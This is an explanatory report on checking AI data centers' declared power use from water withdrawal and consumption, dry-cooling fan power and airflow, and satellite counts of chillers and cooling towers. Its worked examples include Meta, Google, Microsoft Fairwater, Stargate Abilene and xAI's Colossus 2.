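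The campus's cooling system is a more ordinary explanation for the gap than diverted power, though diverted power could in principle explain it too. According to Flatwater Free Press' *Data centers can guzzle serious water*, the campus combines evaporative cooling with closed-loop cooling, which can run for years on the same liquid. Most of the heat probably went into the air without evaporating any water. The earlier years fit this explanation, since the campus's electricity use nearly doubled between 2020 and 2022 while its water withdrawal fell from 108 to 101 million liters.

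Meta's other campuses differ too widely for a company-wide conversion factor to help. The last column below gives the heat the water could have absorbed if all of it had evaporated, as a share of the site's 2024 electricity use.

| Meta site | Electricity (MWh) | Water withdrawn (million liters) | Liters per kWh | Heat the water could absorb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest City, North Carolina | 535,555 | 16 | 0.03 | 2% |
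| Sarpy, Nebraska | 1,258,239 | 142 | 0.11 | 8% |
| Prineville, Oregon | 1,728,291 | 328 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Clonee, Ireland | 1,076,961 | 571 | 0.53 | 36% |
| Gallatin, Tennessee | 359,730 | 205 | 0.57 | 39% |
| Mesa, Arizona | 24,657 | 57 | 2.31 | 156% |

The ratio also changes over time at a single site. At Prineville, electricity use doubled between 2020 and 2023 while water withdrawal fell by 60 percent. A checker who estimated computing from water withdrawal would have reported a large drop. In 2024, electricity use rose by another 26 percent and water withdrawal by 82 percent. At Gallatin, electricity use tripled from 2023 to 2024, while water withdrawal rose from 3 million liters to 205 million.

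Amazon's description of its cooling helps explain why water use may not track power use. About 90 percent of the time, its data centers blow outside air past the servers and use no water. Above roughly 85°F (29°C), the air first passes through a wet medium, where evaporation cools it by 5 to 10 degrees. The amount of water used depends on the airflow, the number of hot hours and how much the air has to cool. With the fans at the same speed, a half-empty hall would evaporate as much water as a full one. Operators also change the temperature at which evaporative cooling starts. In Northern Virginia, Amazon's water use fell by 42 percent in a year although demand for computing grew.

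Mesa is the only site in the table where the method would have led to an accusation of under-declared power use. The water withdrawn there could have absorbed 38,500 MWh of heat, but Meta declared only 24,657 MWh of electricity. However, Mesa is a new desert site with a small load. If a quarter of the water was drained as blowdown, the estimate would fall to 28,900 MWh. A latent share above 100 percent, which is plausible in hot, dry air, could account for the remaining gap, as could water used to fill new pipes or for landscaping. A checker would want at least a second year of data before raising the discrepancy.

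Published tables also contain plain mistakes. Meta's index lists the 2021 water consumption of its data centers as 162 million liters and that of its offices as 2,406 million. The data center figure was 2,197 million the year before and 2,511 million the year after. The same two 2021 numbers appear in a separate breakdown by areas with and without water stress, so somebody almost certainly copied them into the wrong rows. The error is easy to catch in a five-year table but would be much harder to catch in a single annual filing.

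### Google's campuses in Oklahoma and Nebraska

Water use and power use should rise and fall together more closely where an operator relies heavily on cooling towers. Google's companywide figures are at least consistent with this. In 2025 its electricity demand rose by 37 percent and its water use by 34 percent, according to Cardinal News.

Google's Pryor campus has the best public water record, because the figures come from a utility. The Frontier's *As data centers boom in Oklahoma, so does water demand* reports figures for July 2024 through June 2025, obtained through an open records request. Google took in more than 1.1 billion gallons and discharged about 253 million. The remaining 847 million gallons, or 3.2 billion liters, mostly evaporated. If all the discharge was blowdown, the towers ran at a little over four cycles of concentration, an ordinary value that makes the data slightly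 more credible.

Evaporating that much water absorbs an average of 247 MW. If evaporation accounted for 65 to 95 percent of the heat the towers rejected, they rejected 260 to 380 MW in total. The campus may have rejected more heat through equipment that uses no water, so this estimate is a rough minimum. An operator that declared 150 MW for those twelve months would need a good explanation. Because the estimate sets no upper limit, it would not cast doubt on a declaration of 600 MW, and an operator that diverted power from such a campus to another site could escape notice.

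Google's Omaha campus shows how hard it is to match a water record with an independent power estimate. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, which draws on satellite images and permits, puts the campus at 158 MW of IT power throughout 2025. Flatwater Free Press reports that Google consumed 732.1 million gallons of water that year across three Nebraska campuses, in Omaha, Papillion and Lincoln. Evaporating that much water would absorb an average of 214 MW of heat, which implies 267 MW in total if evaporation removes 80 percent of the heat. Comparing that total with the estimate for Omaha alone would wrongly suggest a hidden load of around 100 MW, because the water figure also covers the other two campuses.

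Subtracting Papillion's water use gives a closer comparison, though it mixes years. Government Technology reports that Papillion consumed 416.9 million gallons in 2024. If it consumed the same amount in 2025, Omaha and Lincoln together consumed 315 million gallons, which implies about 115 MW at the same latent share. That is well below Epoch AI's figure for Omaha alone, but the gap has several ordinary explanations and isn't evidence against Google. Epoch AI estimates how much IT power the buildings can support, and the servers may have drawn much less on average. Papillion may have used less water in 2025 than in 2024, or Omaha may have rejected some of its heat without evaporation. A separate water reading for Omaha and a year of electricity bills would each remove one of the unknowns.

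### Which water does the figure count?

Withdrawal and consumption are the easiest figures to confuse. Google's campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, withdrew 1,746 million gallons in 2025 and consumed about 1.3 billion. Treating all the withdrawn water as evaporated would inflate the heat estimate by a third, or roughly 130 MW. Meta reports only withdrawal for individual sites. A US Senate bill, S. 4213, defines water use as a data center's on-site consumption, which is better for estimating heat. Consumption is still not quite the same as evaporation, because it also includes water sprinkled on a lawn.

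A site cooled with reclaimed water can look far smaller than it is to a checker who asks only the drinking-water utility, whose records might show little more than the supply to the bathrooms. Amazon cools 26 facilities entirely with treated wastewater and has contracts for 130 more.

A meter that also serves offices or grounds has the opposite effect. Meta's offices withdrew 1,492 million liters in 2024, about 4.1 liters for each kilowatt-hour they used, and consumed only a tenth of that water. Construction can also use a lot of water. Meta excludes it from its site figures but says in a footnote that building data centers used another 1,019 million liters in 2024, a quarter of what its operating data centers withdrew. A utility meter at a half-built campus may well count both construction and operating water.

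Water totals also depend on the reporting period. The Frontier's figure for Pryor runs from July to June, while Google's figure of 1,397 million gallons is for calendar 2025 and is about 27 percent higher. Without monthly readings, outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from new load, hot weather or changes in how the towers ran. An annual total also doesn't show when new load was added. A hall that opened in October adds little water before the following summer, even if it runs at full power from its first day.

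The largest water figures in the public debate are for "indirect" water, which power plants use to generate a data center's electricity. Meta's indirect water use was 72 billion liters in 2024, roughly 24 times what its data centers consumed on site. Applying the evaporation benchmark to that water would give about 49 terawatt-hours of electricity, but Meta used only 18 in total. Analysts generally estimate indirect water by multiplying electricity use by a factor for the local mix of power plants, so even a correct conversion would only recover the declared electricity use.

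## What remains to be checked when a site uses dry cooling?

At Meta's Sarpy County campus, evaporated water could account for at most an eighth of the heat. Many of the AI sites that companies opened or announced in 2025 and 2026 evaporate no cooling water at all, so a checker can learn almost nothing about their power use from their water bills. The heat leaves these sites as warm air, which nobody meters. A checker can still examine the airflow, the fans' electricity use and the size of the equipment, but all three are hard to convert into megawatts.

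### Cooling without evaporation

A dry cooler is a large finned coil with fans, which the chip maker NVIDIA compares to a car radiator. Liquid from the building flows through the coil while the fans blow outdoor air across it to remove heat. The liquid can't leave colder than the air, so a dry cooler alone can't supply 25°C water on a 35°C afternoon. An air-cooled chiller can, because its compressor makes the refrigerant hotter than the outdoor air, which can then carry the heat away. Some chillers also have a dry-cooling coil. According to the manufacturer Trane (2026), returning water passes through this coil first in cool weather, which reduces the compressor's work.

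Chips that tolerate warm water need chillers less often. ASHRAE classifies liquid cooling by the warmest water the equipment can accept, from 17°C to 45°C and above. Ko, Sur and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus*, note that a dry cooler could not supply 32°C water through a summer in Tampa, Florida, but in their simulation one supplied 45°C water there all year. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* gives 45°C as the limit for the company's Rubin generation of AI servers. The liquid leaves the chips at about 55°C and goes to dry coolers. Chillers might run for 1 percent of the year in some climates.

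Operators often describe these systems as "closed-loop", which means only that the same liquid keeps circulating past the servers. The loop can still pass its heat to equipment that evaporates water. Meta's *Breaking Ground on Our New AI-Optimized Data Center in El Paso* (2025) describes a closed-loop system that will use no water "for a majority of the year", so the system will presumably use some in the hot months.

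### How common dry cooling is at AI sites

Several of the largest AI developers have made dry cooling their standard:

- **Microsoft** has used designs that evaporate no cooling water for all its new data centers since August 2024, according to Microsoft's *Sustainable by design* (2024), though it expected these sites to start opening only in late 2027. Its Fairwater site in Wisconsin cools over 90 percent of its capacity this way, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025). The rest uses outdoor air, with water on the hottest days. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a second Fairwater site, near Atlanta, whose first fill of water should last at least six years.
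- **Oracle** is building closed-loop sites without evaporation in New Mexico, Michigan, Wisconsin and Texas, according to Grizzel (2026), in *Closed-loop cooling in Oracle AI data centers*.
- **Crusoe**, which built the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, uses air-cooled chillers there, according to Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings were running by November 2026, with 824 MW of IT power.
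- **Meta** calls a closed loop with dry coolers its "typical" design, depending on local conditions, in Meta's *Advancing Water Stewardship in Our Data Center Communities* (2025).

Amazon is the main exception among these companies. It still evaporates water during the hottest hours because, according to Amazon, chillers typically need 25 to 35 percent more electricity, often when the grid is under the most strain. These companies' documents describe designs, some for unfinished buildings, and are not a full count of sites, but they show that a checker should expect dry cooling at many of the sites that matter most.

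### How the water signal fades

Average water use across operators' fleets was well below the full-evaporation benchmark of 1.48 liters per kilowatt-hour even before most of the new dry sites opened. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* lists 2024 figures for the US data centers of five very large operators, which together consumed 31.5 billion liters of water and 64 terawatt-hours of electricity. Evaporating all that water would have absorbed a third of the heat from that electricity.

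Amazon's worldwide average of 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour accounts for about 8 percent of the heat, since evaporating 1.48 liters removes one kilowatt-hour and 0.12 / 1.48 = 0.08. This is an upper limit, because Amazon's *Water stewardship* defines the figure as water withdrawn per kilowatt-hour of IT energy, and some of that water may be drained without evaporating. If a third is drained, the share falls to about 5 percent. To estimate the total heat from this water, a checker would have to multiply the heat it removes by an unknown factor between 12 and 20.

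The cooling system at Abilene uses almost no water from which to estimate power. Crusoe expects maintenance of the system to use about 12,625 gallons (48,000 liters) per building each year. Epoch AI puts each building at 103 MW of IT power, or about 900,000 MWh a year at full load, so the water use is about 0.00005 liters per kilowatt-hour. Even if all the water evaporated, it would absorb only as much heat as the building produces in about 20 minutes.

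The first fill of the loop is much larger, at one million gallons per building. Crusoe gives 1.7 million gallons for its typical system. The volume depends on the size of the pipes and tanks, and is the same whether the servers run at full power or sit idle.

A dry-cooled site buys water mostly for its staff. Meta expects its data center in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, to use less water than two full-service restaurants. Water records can therefore still reveal that a site has falsely declared itself fully dry. If a site declared fully dry bought 50 million liters over a three-month summer, undeclared evaporative equipment might be removing roughly 16 MW of heat. The checker would first have to rule out irrigation, construction and leaks.

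### Hybrid systems and hot days

Hybrid systems use outdoor air or dry coolers for most of the year and evaporate water in hot weather. In Georgia, Microsoft uses outside air for about 85 percent of the year and evaporates water on roughly the 55 hottest days. A site that spread its annual water use evenly over 55 days would use 6.6 times its annual daily average on each of them. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* reports that the peak is often 6 times the average and sometimes more than 10 times, so this seasonal pattern is probably common.

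Annual water use at such a site depends more on the weather than on the load. A site that evaporates 100 million liters in a year with 55 hot days would evaporate about 73 million in a year with 40, even if the servers drew the same power. If the operator then doubled the load from November to February for a large training run, the recorded water use would not change.

Control settings affect water use here, as they do with cooling towers. Amazon compared two identical data centers on one campus and found that the one running at higher temperatures used about 50 percent less water.

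Some hybrid systems use dry equipment and cooling towers in sequence. At the small Colorado data center discussed earlier, run by what is now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a dry cooler removes heat first when temperatures permit, and the cooling towers remove the rest.

Daily water readings during a heat wave are more informative than annual totals. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* describes an unnamed company's site in Indiana that is allocated 8 million gallons of water and 4 million gallons of wastewater capacity a day. The company's description of its cooling system matches Meta's, as quoted in *Meta Unveils Plans for a 1GW Data Center Campus in Indiana* (Oladimeji, 2026). If the site used both allocations in full, it would evaporate the other 4 million gallons each day, enough to absorb an average of 430 MW of heat. That would be a large part of the heat from a one-gigawatt campus,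 but in cool weather the same meter would record almost no water use.

### How much air must carry the heat

For a dry cooler or an air-cooled chiller, the heat balance is

heat = air density × airflow × specific heat × temperature rise.

Near sea level, a cubic meter of air has a mass of about 1.2 kilograms and absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules for each degree it warms. Carrying away 100 MW with a 10°C rise therefore takes about 8,300 cubic meters of air, or roughly ten tonnes, every second. Water warming by the same 10°C would need a flow of only 2.4 cubic meters per second, and an inspector could meter it in the pipes.

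If the 100 MW is IT power, the airflow is higher still. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* that US facilities serving AI equipment had an average PUE of 1.145 in 2024. At that PUE, the site would reject 114.5 MW of heat and need about 9,500 cubic meters of air per second for the same temperature rise.

The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to measure. The air leaves through dozens or hundreds of fans, and its speed varies across each opening, so one reading at the center of a fan could be far from the average. Wind disturbs the flow, and fans may switch on and off during the survey. The checker must also weight the temperature readings by airflow, because a hot patch with little airflow carries little heat.

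The temperature rise is a small difference between two larger numbers, so an error of 1°C in a rise of 10°C changes the heat estimate by 10 percent. Exhaust that drifts back into the intakes can cause a larger error. Suppose a weather station reads 35°C, but the air enters the coils at 37°C and leaves at 45°C. The true rise is 8°C, but a checker who uses the weather station's reading calculates 10°C and overestimates the heat by 25 percent.

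Air density adds a smaller error, which the checker can mostly correct. At an altitude of 1,600 meters, air is about 15 percent less dense than at sea level, so the same volume carries less heat. After that correction, independent errors of 10 percent in airflow and 10 percent in temperature rise would still give a combined error of about 14 percent. Keeping the error that low would take many sensors and the operator's cooperation.

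### What fan power reveals

Fan power is easier to measure than airflow. For a fan pushing air through an unchanged coil, three approximate rules, the fan laws, apply:

- Airflow is proportional to fan speed.
- Pressure is proportional to speed squared.
- Power is proportional to speed cubed, because power is airflow times pressure.

A fan uses about 51 percent of its full power at 80 percent of full speed, and an eighth at half speed. This helps a checker who estimates airflow from fan power, because a 10 percent error in power produces only about a 3 percent error in airflow.

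But the checker also needs to know how much heat each cubic meter of air picked up. Suppose 55°C water enters the coils, and the coils always warm the air by half the difference between the incoming air and water temperatures. The table shows how much air the fans must move to remove the same 100 MW in different weather.

| Outdoor air | Temperature rise of the air | Airflow (cubic meters per second) | Fan power relative to a 35°C day |
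|---|---|---|---|
| 35°C | 10°C | 8,300 | 100% |
| 25°C | 15°C | 5,500 | 30% |
| 15°C | 20°C | 4,150 | 13% |
| 5°C | 25°C | 3,300 | 6% |

Fan power falls by a factor of about 16 between the hottest and coldest rows, even though the computing load stays the same. In a real coil the drop would probably be steeper, because slow-moving air has more time to warm up. A fan reading is therefore of little use without the outdoor temperature.

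Fan power can be quite informative when the intake air temperature is also known. Suppose an inspector has calibrated the fans on a 35°C day at a known load of 100 MW. At the same load on a 25°C day, the fans should use 30 percent as much power, but the inspector finds them using 50 percent. Airflow is then 79 percent of its hot-day value, and each cubic meter of air carries 1.5 times as much heat, so the site is rejecting about 119 MW. An error of 2°C in the intake temperature would change this estimate by about 7 percent.

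The calculation assumes that all the fans change speed together. If the operator instead switches fixed-speed fans on and off, the cube law does not apply, and total fan power is roughly proportional to the number running. Dirt on the coils also changes the relationship, so the inspector would have to recalibrate from time to time.

Ko and colleagues simulated a data center with a peak IT load of 2,143 kW. Over several summer days, as the load moved between 75 and 100 percent, the dry-cooler fan drew between 8.6 and 17.0 kW, following both load and outdoor temperature. The simple cube law for fans would predict a 2.4-fold increase from the change in load alone, but the highest simulated power was only about twice the lowest, so the simulated fan evidently didn't follow that law. Their validation also did not cover fan electricity, so these figures are only a rough guide.

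In the same simulation, dry coolers used far less electricity than a conventional plant with a chiller and a cooling tower, which drew 260 to 386 kW for a similar load over the same days. Switching to warm-water dry cooling therefore removes the water record and cuts the cooling plant's electricity use to about a twentieth. Compressor power can help reveal an undeclared hall that draws its electricity from an unmetered cable but shares the site's chillers. If those chillers use one unit of electricity for every five units of heat they remove, a hidden 20 MW hall adds about 4 MW to the metered cooling power. With dry coolers, it would add only a fraction of a megawatt.

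Because the fans use so little power, an operator could also run them faster than necessary to hide that it had diverted some of its declared power elsewhere. In the example above, an operator that had diverted 19 MW could make 100 MW look like 119 MW with less than 200 kW of extra fan power, if full fan power is about 0.8 percent of the heat, as in the simulation. The faster fans would overcool the returning liquid, so a checker who also recorded the liquid's temperature could notice. Hiding extra heat by slowing the fans would be harder, because the liquid would get hotter until the chips had to slow down or shut off.

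An inspector also has to decide whose fan readings to trust. The fans' electronic drives record speed and power, but the operator controls the drives. Independent meters on the fan circuits would be better, though they would miss any dry cooler on an undeclared circuit.

### Why chiller capacity can mislead

At Abilene, all the heat in the facility's water loop leaves through air-cooled chillers. These must be able to remove the full heat load on a hot day, so their combined capacity is a reasonable guide to the most power the site could draw. Chiller capacity is not a reliable guide at sites where dry coolers remove most of the heat.

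A site with 100 MW of IT power could have anywhere from zero to more than 100 MW of chiller capacity. A fully liquid-cooled site in a cool climate might have no chillers. Another might use dry coolers for the chips and a small chiller for the parts that still depend on air. Ko and colleagues model such a plant, with 20 percent of the servers' heat going into the room. At that share, the chiller would need to remove only about 20 MW plus some electrical losses. A third site might have enough chillers for the entire load but use them only a few days a year.

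Knowing the chip generation narrows this range. NVIDIA says that every component in its Rubin servers is liquid-cooled, whereas *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* says that air removes about 20 percent or more of the heat from liquid-cooled AI racks. But a site may house several generations of chips, and storage and other conventional equipment may still need cold air. A checker would have to add the dry coolers' capacity to that of the chillers without counting backup equipment twice.

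A correct estimate of heat can still give the wrong IT power on a hot day. In the Tampa simulation, the warm-water site had an annual PUE of 1.25 but a peak of 1.48. A checker who measured the site's heat at that peak and divided by the annual PUE would overestimate IT power by 18 percent. Using a PUE for the same hours as the heat measurement would avoid the error.

### Does dry cooling make a site easier to see?

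A site that uses dry cooling has no cooling-water record to check, but more of its cooling equipment may be visible. In the earlier cooling-tower examples, each kilogram of air picked up 30 kilojoules of heat, much of it as water vapor. Dry air that warms by 10°C picks up only about 10 kilojoules per kilogram, so dry equipment needs about three times the fan area to remove the same heat at the same air speed.

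Published figures for Fairwater, in Wisconsin, allow a rough check of its fan count against its capacity. The site has 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, and CRN's *Microsoft Unveils 'World's Most Powerful AI Datacenter,' President Brad Smith Says* gives its capacity as 337.6 MW. If the fans cool 90 percent of that load, each removes almost 1.8 MW, plus heat from the chillers' compressors. If the air warms by 10°C, it would leave each fan at about 5 meters per second. That speed is plausible, so the fan count and capacity are at least consistent.

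The fans would cover about 6,400 square meters, or 2,100 per 100 MW, if they were set side by side in square cells. A cooling tower whose air picks up 30 kilojoules per kilogram would need about 700 square meters per 100 MW at the same air speed. This supports the argument that dry equipment takes more space, but the tower figure is calculated, not measured. A proper test would compare manufacturers' dimensions for units rated in the same weather.

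heise online's *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center"* observes that Fairwater's cooling systems take up almost as much space as its hardware. The fan cells alone are much smaller than that, at under 6 percent of the 1.2 million square feet under the site's roofs. If the observation is right, most of the cooling area must be pipes, other machinery and the gaps between units, which vary with the layout of the site. Total cooling area would then be a poor measure of heat.

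Warmer coolant also reduces the extra space that dry cooling needs. If the air warms by 20°C instead of 10°C, the dry equipment needs only about 1.5 times the fan area of the tower. NVIDIA says its warm-water design takes "dramatically less space", but it is comparing the design with traditional air-cooling equipment, not with cooling towers. An outsider who can count the fans and chillers in satellite images can still estimate the most power a site could draw, but the count doesn't show how much power the site is using.

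## What can cooling equipment seen from above say about power?

Epoch AI counts fans and chillers in satellite images to estimate the power of AI data centers, and its public database covered 99 of them in late 2026. The count gives an upper limit on the power a site can draw, usually correct to within a factor of about 1.4. That was precise enough to contradict a well-publicized claim about what is now the largest known AI data center. But installed equipment doesn't show how much power the servers are using, and some very large sites have no cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

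### From fans to megawatts

Modern AI data centers produce so much heat that most need cooling equipment outdoors, around the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its analysts estimate power from that equipment. They first identify the type of equipment, preferably from images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. Cooling towers are blocks with a few large fan openings on top. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans, 24 apiece at Stargate Abilene.

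Chillers that work with cooling towers are harder to see because they are usually indoors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. This has little effect on the estimate, since their heat still has to leave through the towers outside.

The analysts then count the units and the fans on each one, and measure the fans' diameter and the unit's floor area. To convert these features into megawatts, Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, a formula that predicts a product's cooling capacity from what is visible on the outside. It uses one formula for air-cooled chillers, based on the number of fans, and another for cooling towers. Two more steps lead to power:

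IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead,

facility power = IT power × peak PUE.

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment must remove along with the servers' heat. Peak PUE is the facility's maximum power divided by its maximum IT power. It is usually a little higher than the annual PUE because cooling takes more electricity on hot days.

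Suppose an image shows 60 chillers and the regression gives 2 MW of cooling capacity for each, or 120 MW in total. Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.1 gives 109 MW of IT power, and multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 153 MW of facility power. Facility power can exceed cooling capacity because a chiller's rating leaves out the heat from its own compressors and fans.

Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE at most sites. Unless it has better evidence, it uses 1.2 for very large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else. For the same number of chillers, using 1.4 instead of 1.2 raises the estimate of facility power by 17 percent. Real values vary at least that much. Google's annual average was 1.09 in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more. To check an operator's declared facility power from its chillers,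 a checker has to guess the PUE or take it from the operator.

### One building in Omaha

Google's Omaha campus provides the clearest published example. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From those features alone, Epoch AI's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons a minute make one cooling-tower ton, and a ton is 4.396 kW of heat. So the permit implies

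144,480 / 3 × 4.396 kW = 212 MW,

which is within 1 percent of the model.

The agreement is impressive, but the permit gives water flow, not heat. Three gallons a minute carry one ton of heat only if the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C) in the tower. If the water at Omaha cooled by 4°C, the same flow would carry about 153 MW. The match therefore shows that the model can work out a tower's nominal size from a photograph, but not how much heat leaves the towers.

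It also doesn't test the step from cooling capacity to IT power. At Omaha, a checker who applied the formulas to the towers alone would credit the building with far more IT power than the 79 MW per building listed on Epoch AI's page for the site. Even if a quarter of the building's heat load came from compressors and other equipment, 210.5 MW of tower capacity could serve about 158 MW of servers, twice the listed figure. Google may have installed spare towers or left room for denser chips. Epoch AI evidently didn't rely on the towers alone, since it also used regulatory filings and data on chips for this site.

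### How accurate the estimates are

According to the product specifications, a unit's real capacity can be as much as twice the model's prediction or as little as half of it, depending on its operating conditions. TechSpot attributes this to fan speed, which makes sense because a satellite image shows a fan's size but not how fast it usually turns.

Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. In other cases, it had a different reference figure, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the model's predictions were 77 to 118 percent of that figure. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the real value. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 71 and 140 MW.

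The 77 to 118 percent range probably overstates the model's accuracy. The largest error was originally higher, and Epoch AI then tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. A model nearly always fits the data used to tune it better than new data, so a proper test would use sites that played no part in the tuning. The factor of 1.4 is safer to use. It implies less precision than Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which described estimating capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins".

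In the earlier worked example, a cooling tower's make-up water alone gave a range of 75 to 144 MW when the true heat was 100 MW. Counting equipment is about as precise and requires no water meter or permission. The two ranges measure different things, though, because water use reflects the heat a site actually rejected.

Other evidence can narrow the range. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power per building, some from reports of the site's capacity and others from its cooling and chip models. The estimates ran from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee, which uses both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. That range is too wide to be of much use for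 checking a declaration. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) now puts the site at 340 MW of IT power, based partly on company disclosures and regulatory filings.

### When the equipment is misread or out of sight

The worst published error came from misidentifying equipment. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook the large fans for cooling towers, and the model estimated 1.5 GW. The analysts recognized this as unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which evaporate no water.

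Fairwater's published capacity is 337.6 MW, so the mistake inflated the estimate more than fourfold. An overestimate is to be expected, because dry equipment needs far more fan area than a cooling tower to remove the same heat. Both kinds of equipment look like rows of big round fans from directly overhead, so a checker needs other evidence to tell them apart. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video for this. Water records could also help, because a site with 1.5 GW of working cooling towers would need a very large water supply.

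The Fairwater error was easy to notice because the answer was absurd. The same error would be harder to notice at a site with both dry coolers and cooling towers. If a quarter of the fans belonged to dry coolers and the analyst treated them all as tower fans, the estimate might be about 20 percent too high, which would still seem plausible.

The cooling model doesn't cover buildings with no obvious cooling fans outside. Amazon's standard data center is one of these, yet according to Epoch AI it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. This is a serious gap, because Epoch AI ranks Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, second in the world by IT power, at 1,037 MW. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* says that the site cools its servers directly with air and has no external cooling infrastructure. The estimate of its power relies instead on satellite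 images, regulatory filings, chip efficiency and third-party reporting.

So a gigawatt of computing can operate without any countable chillers. An operator could adopt the same design to hide its capacity. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips pack more power into each rack, which seems right because air cools dense racks poorly. But New Carlisle is still growing, and Epoch AI projects that it will reach 1,925 MW of IT power by early 2028.

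### The gigawatt claim at Colossus 2

The best test of the method against a public claim came in January 2026. On January 17 Elon Musk posted that Colossus 2, the second Memphis site of xAI, the AI company he founded and now part of SpaceX, was operational. He called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world" and promised an upgrade to 1.5 GW in April. Two days later Epoch AI replied publicly that the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, "even in winter conditions". According to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), the site had about 350 MW of cooling capacity, and Epoch AI expected the site to reach 1 GW in May.

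The gap was too wide for the model's errors to explain. SpaceX later stated in a securities filing that the site's first 110,000 chips and their servers accounted for about 210 MW, or 1.9 kW per chip. At that rate, 550,000 chips would need about 1,050 MW before counting anything else in the building. The site's cooling could support at most a third of those chips. Even if the model had underestimated every cooling unit by a factor of two, the site would have had only 700 MW of cooling.

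Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists what the images showed before and after the claim:

| Date | Cooling equipment | IT power (Epoch AI's estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| September 8, 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW | Not yet running |
| October 19, 2025 | Consistent with the first group of chips | 239 MW |
| January 13, 2026 | More chillers; one large dry-cooling array almost complete, two under construction | 239 MW |
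| April 6, 2026 | First array running, second half finished, another just begun | 490 MW |
| June 15, 2026 | Enough for about 850 MW of IT power | 946 MW |

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, also estimated that about 200 MW of cooling was installed in the first six months, as in the early count, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*.

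The nearest thing to a reply from SpaceX is its *S-1/A*, which describes the Colossus 2 data centers as part of a "gigawatt-scale AI training cluster" and defines "gigawatt-scale" as designed to generate, transmit or consume about a gigawatt or more. A site can meet that definition long before it draws a gigawatt. If Musk meant a gigawatt in this sense, he was describing a design, but the promise to upgrade to 1.5 GW in April suggests he meant a gigawatt already in place.

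Epoch AI quotes the original version of the filing, in which SpaceX listed a first group of chips at about 210 MW, a second at 220 MW, and over 400 MW more in the "next phase of expansion". SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, so it wrote this after Musk's post. If the last phase was still to come at that point, the site can't have had much more than 430 MW of servers in January. Epoch AI partly relied on its own images to match the phases to dates, so the filing isn't fully independent evidence for each row of the table, but it confirms that the January claim was far too high.

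By June the cooling estimate looked slightly low. Epoch AI calculated 850 MW of IT power from the equipment but lists 946 MW for that month, about 11 percent more, because it gave more weight to the filing. The power supply provided another check. The site had no grid connection, and Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, estimated from mid-May satellite images that it had 59 gas turbines with about 1.3 GW of generating capacity. A checker can rule out a claimed load if either the cooling or the power supply is too small for it.

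Estimating a site's current power from an image is also much easier than forecasting its future power. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power in February 2026, which was months too early. Images also become outdated quickly at a site growing this fast. Between April 6 and June 15, its estimated IT power rose by 456 MW, or 6.5 MW a day. A checker using a month-old image could have missed almost 200 MW, more than many data centers use.

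### Why capacity is a ceiling

Cooling equipment limits the load a site can sustain because servers that can't shed their heat have to slow down or switch off within minutes. Cooling capacity can therefore show that a declared load is impossibly high, as at Colossus 2, but not how much power the site is using. A site with 350 MW of cooling might be drawing 300 MW or nothing.

Most sites draw well below the limit. Epoch AI puts average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A site with 100 MW of capacity would therefore use roughly 526,000 to 701,000 MWh a year, compared with 876,000 MWh if it ran at full capacity all year. Even an honest operator will usually report less annual electricity use than its cooling equipment could support.

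Spare units account for some of the surplus. An operator that needs six chillers on the hottest afternoon might install a seventh to keep the site running while one is under repair. Counting all seven overstates the load by 17 percent. The spare looks like the others from above, and operators may rotate which one sits idle so that each gets some use.

Construction in stages adds further uncertainty because cooling equipment often appears months before the servers it will serve. At Omaha, Epoch AI saw fans on two of the third building's cooling towers in October 2025, but estimates that the building began operating only at the end of June 2026. A tower without its fans doesn't yet count as capacity, so analysts have to judge whether each unit is finished. Thermal images can help. In SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a drone survey found a 50 MW building with its rooftop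 cooling installed but entirely cold.

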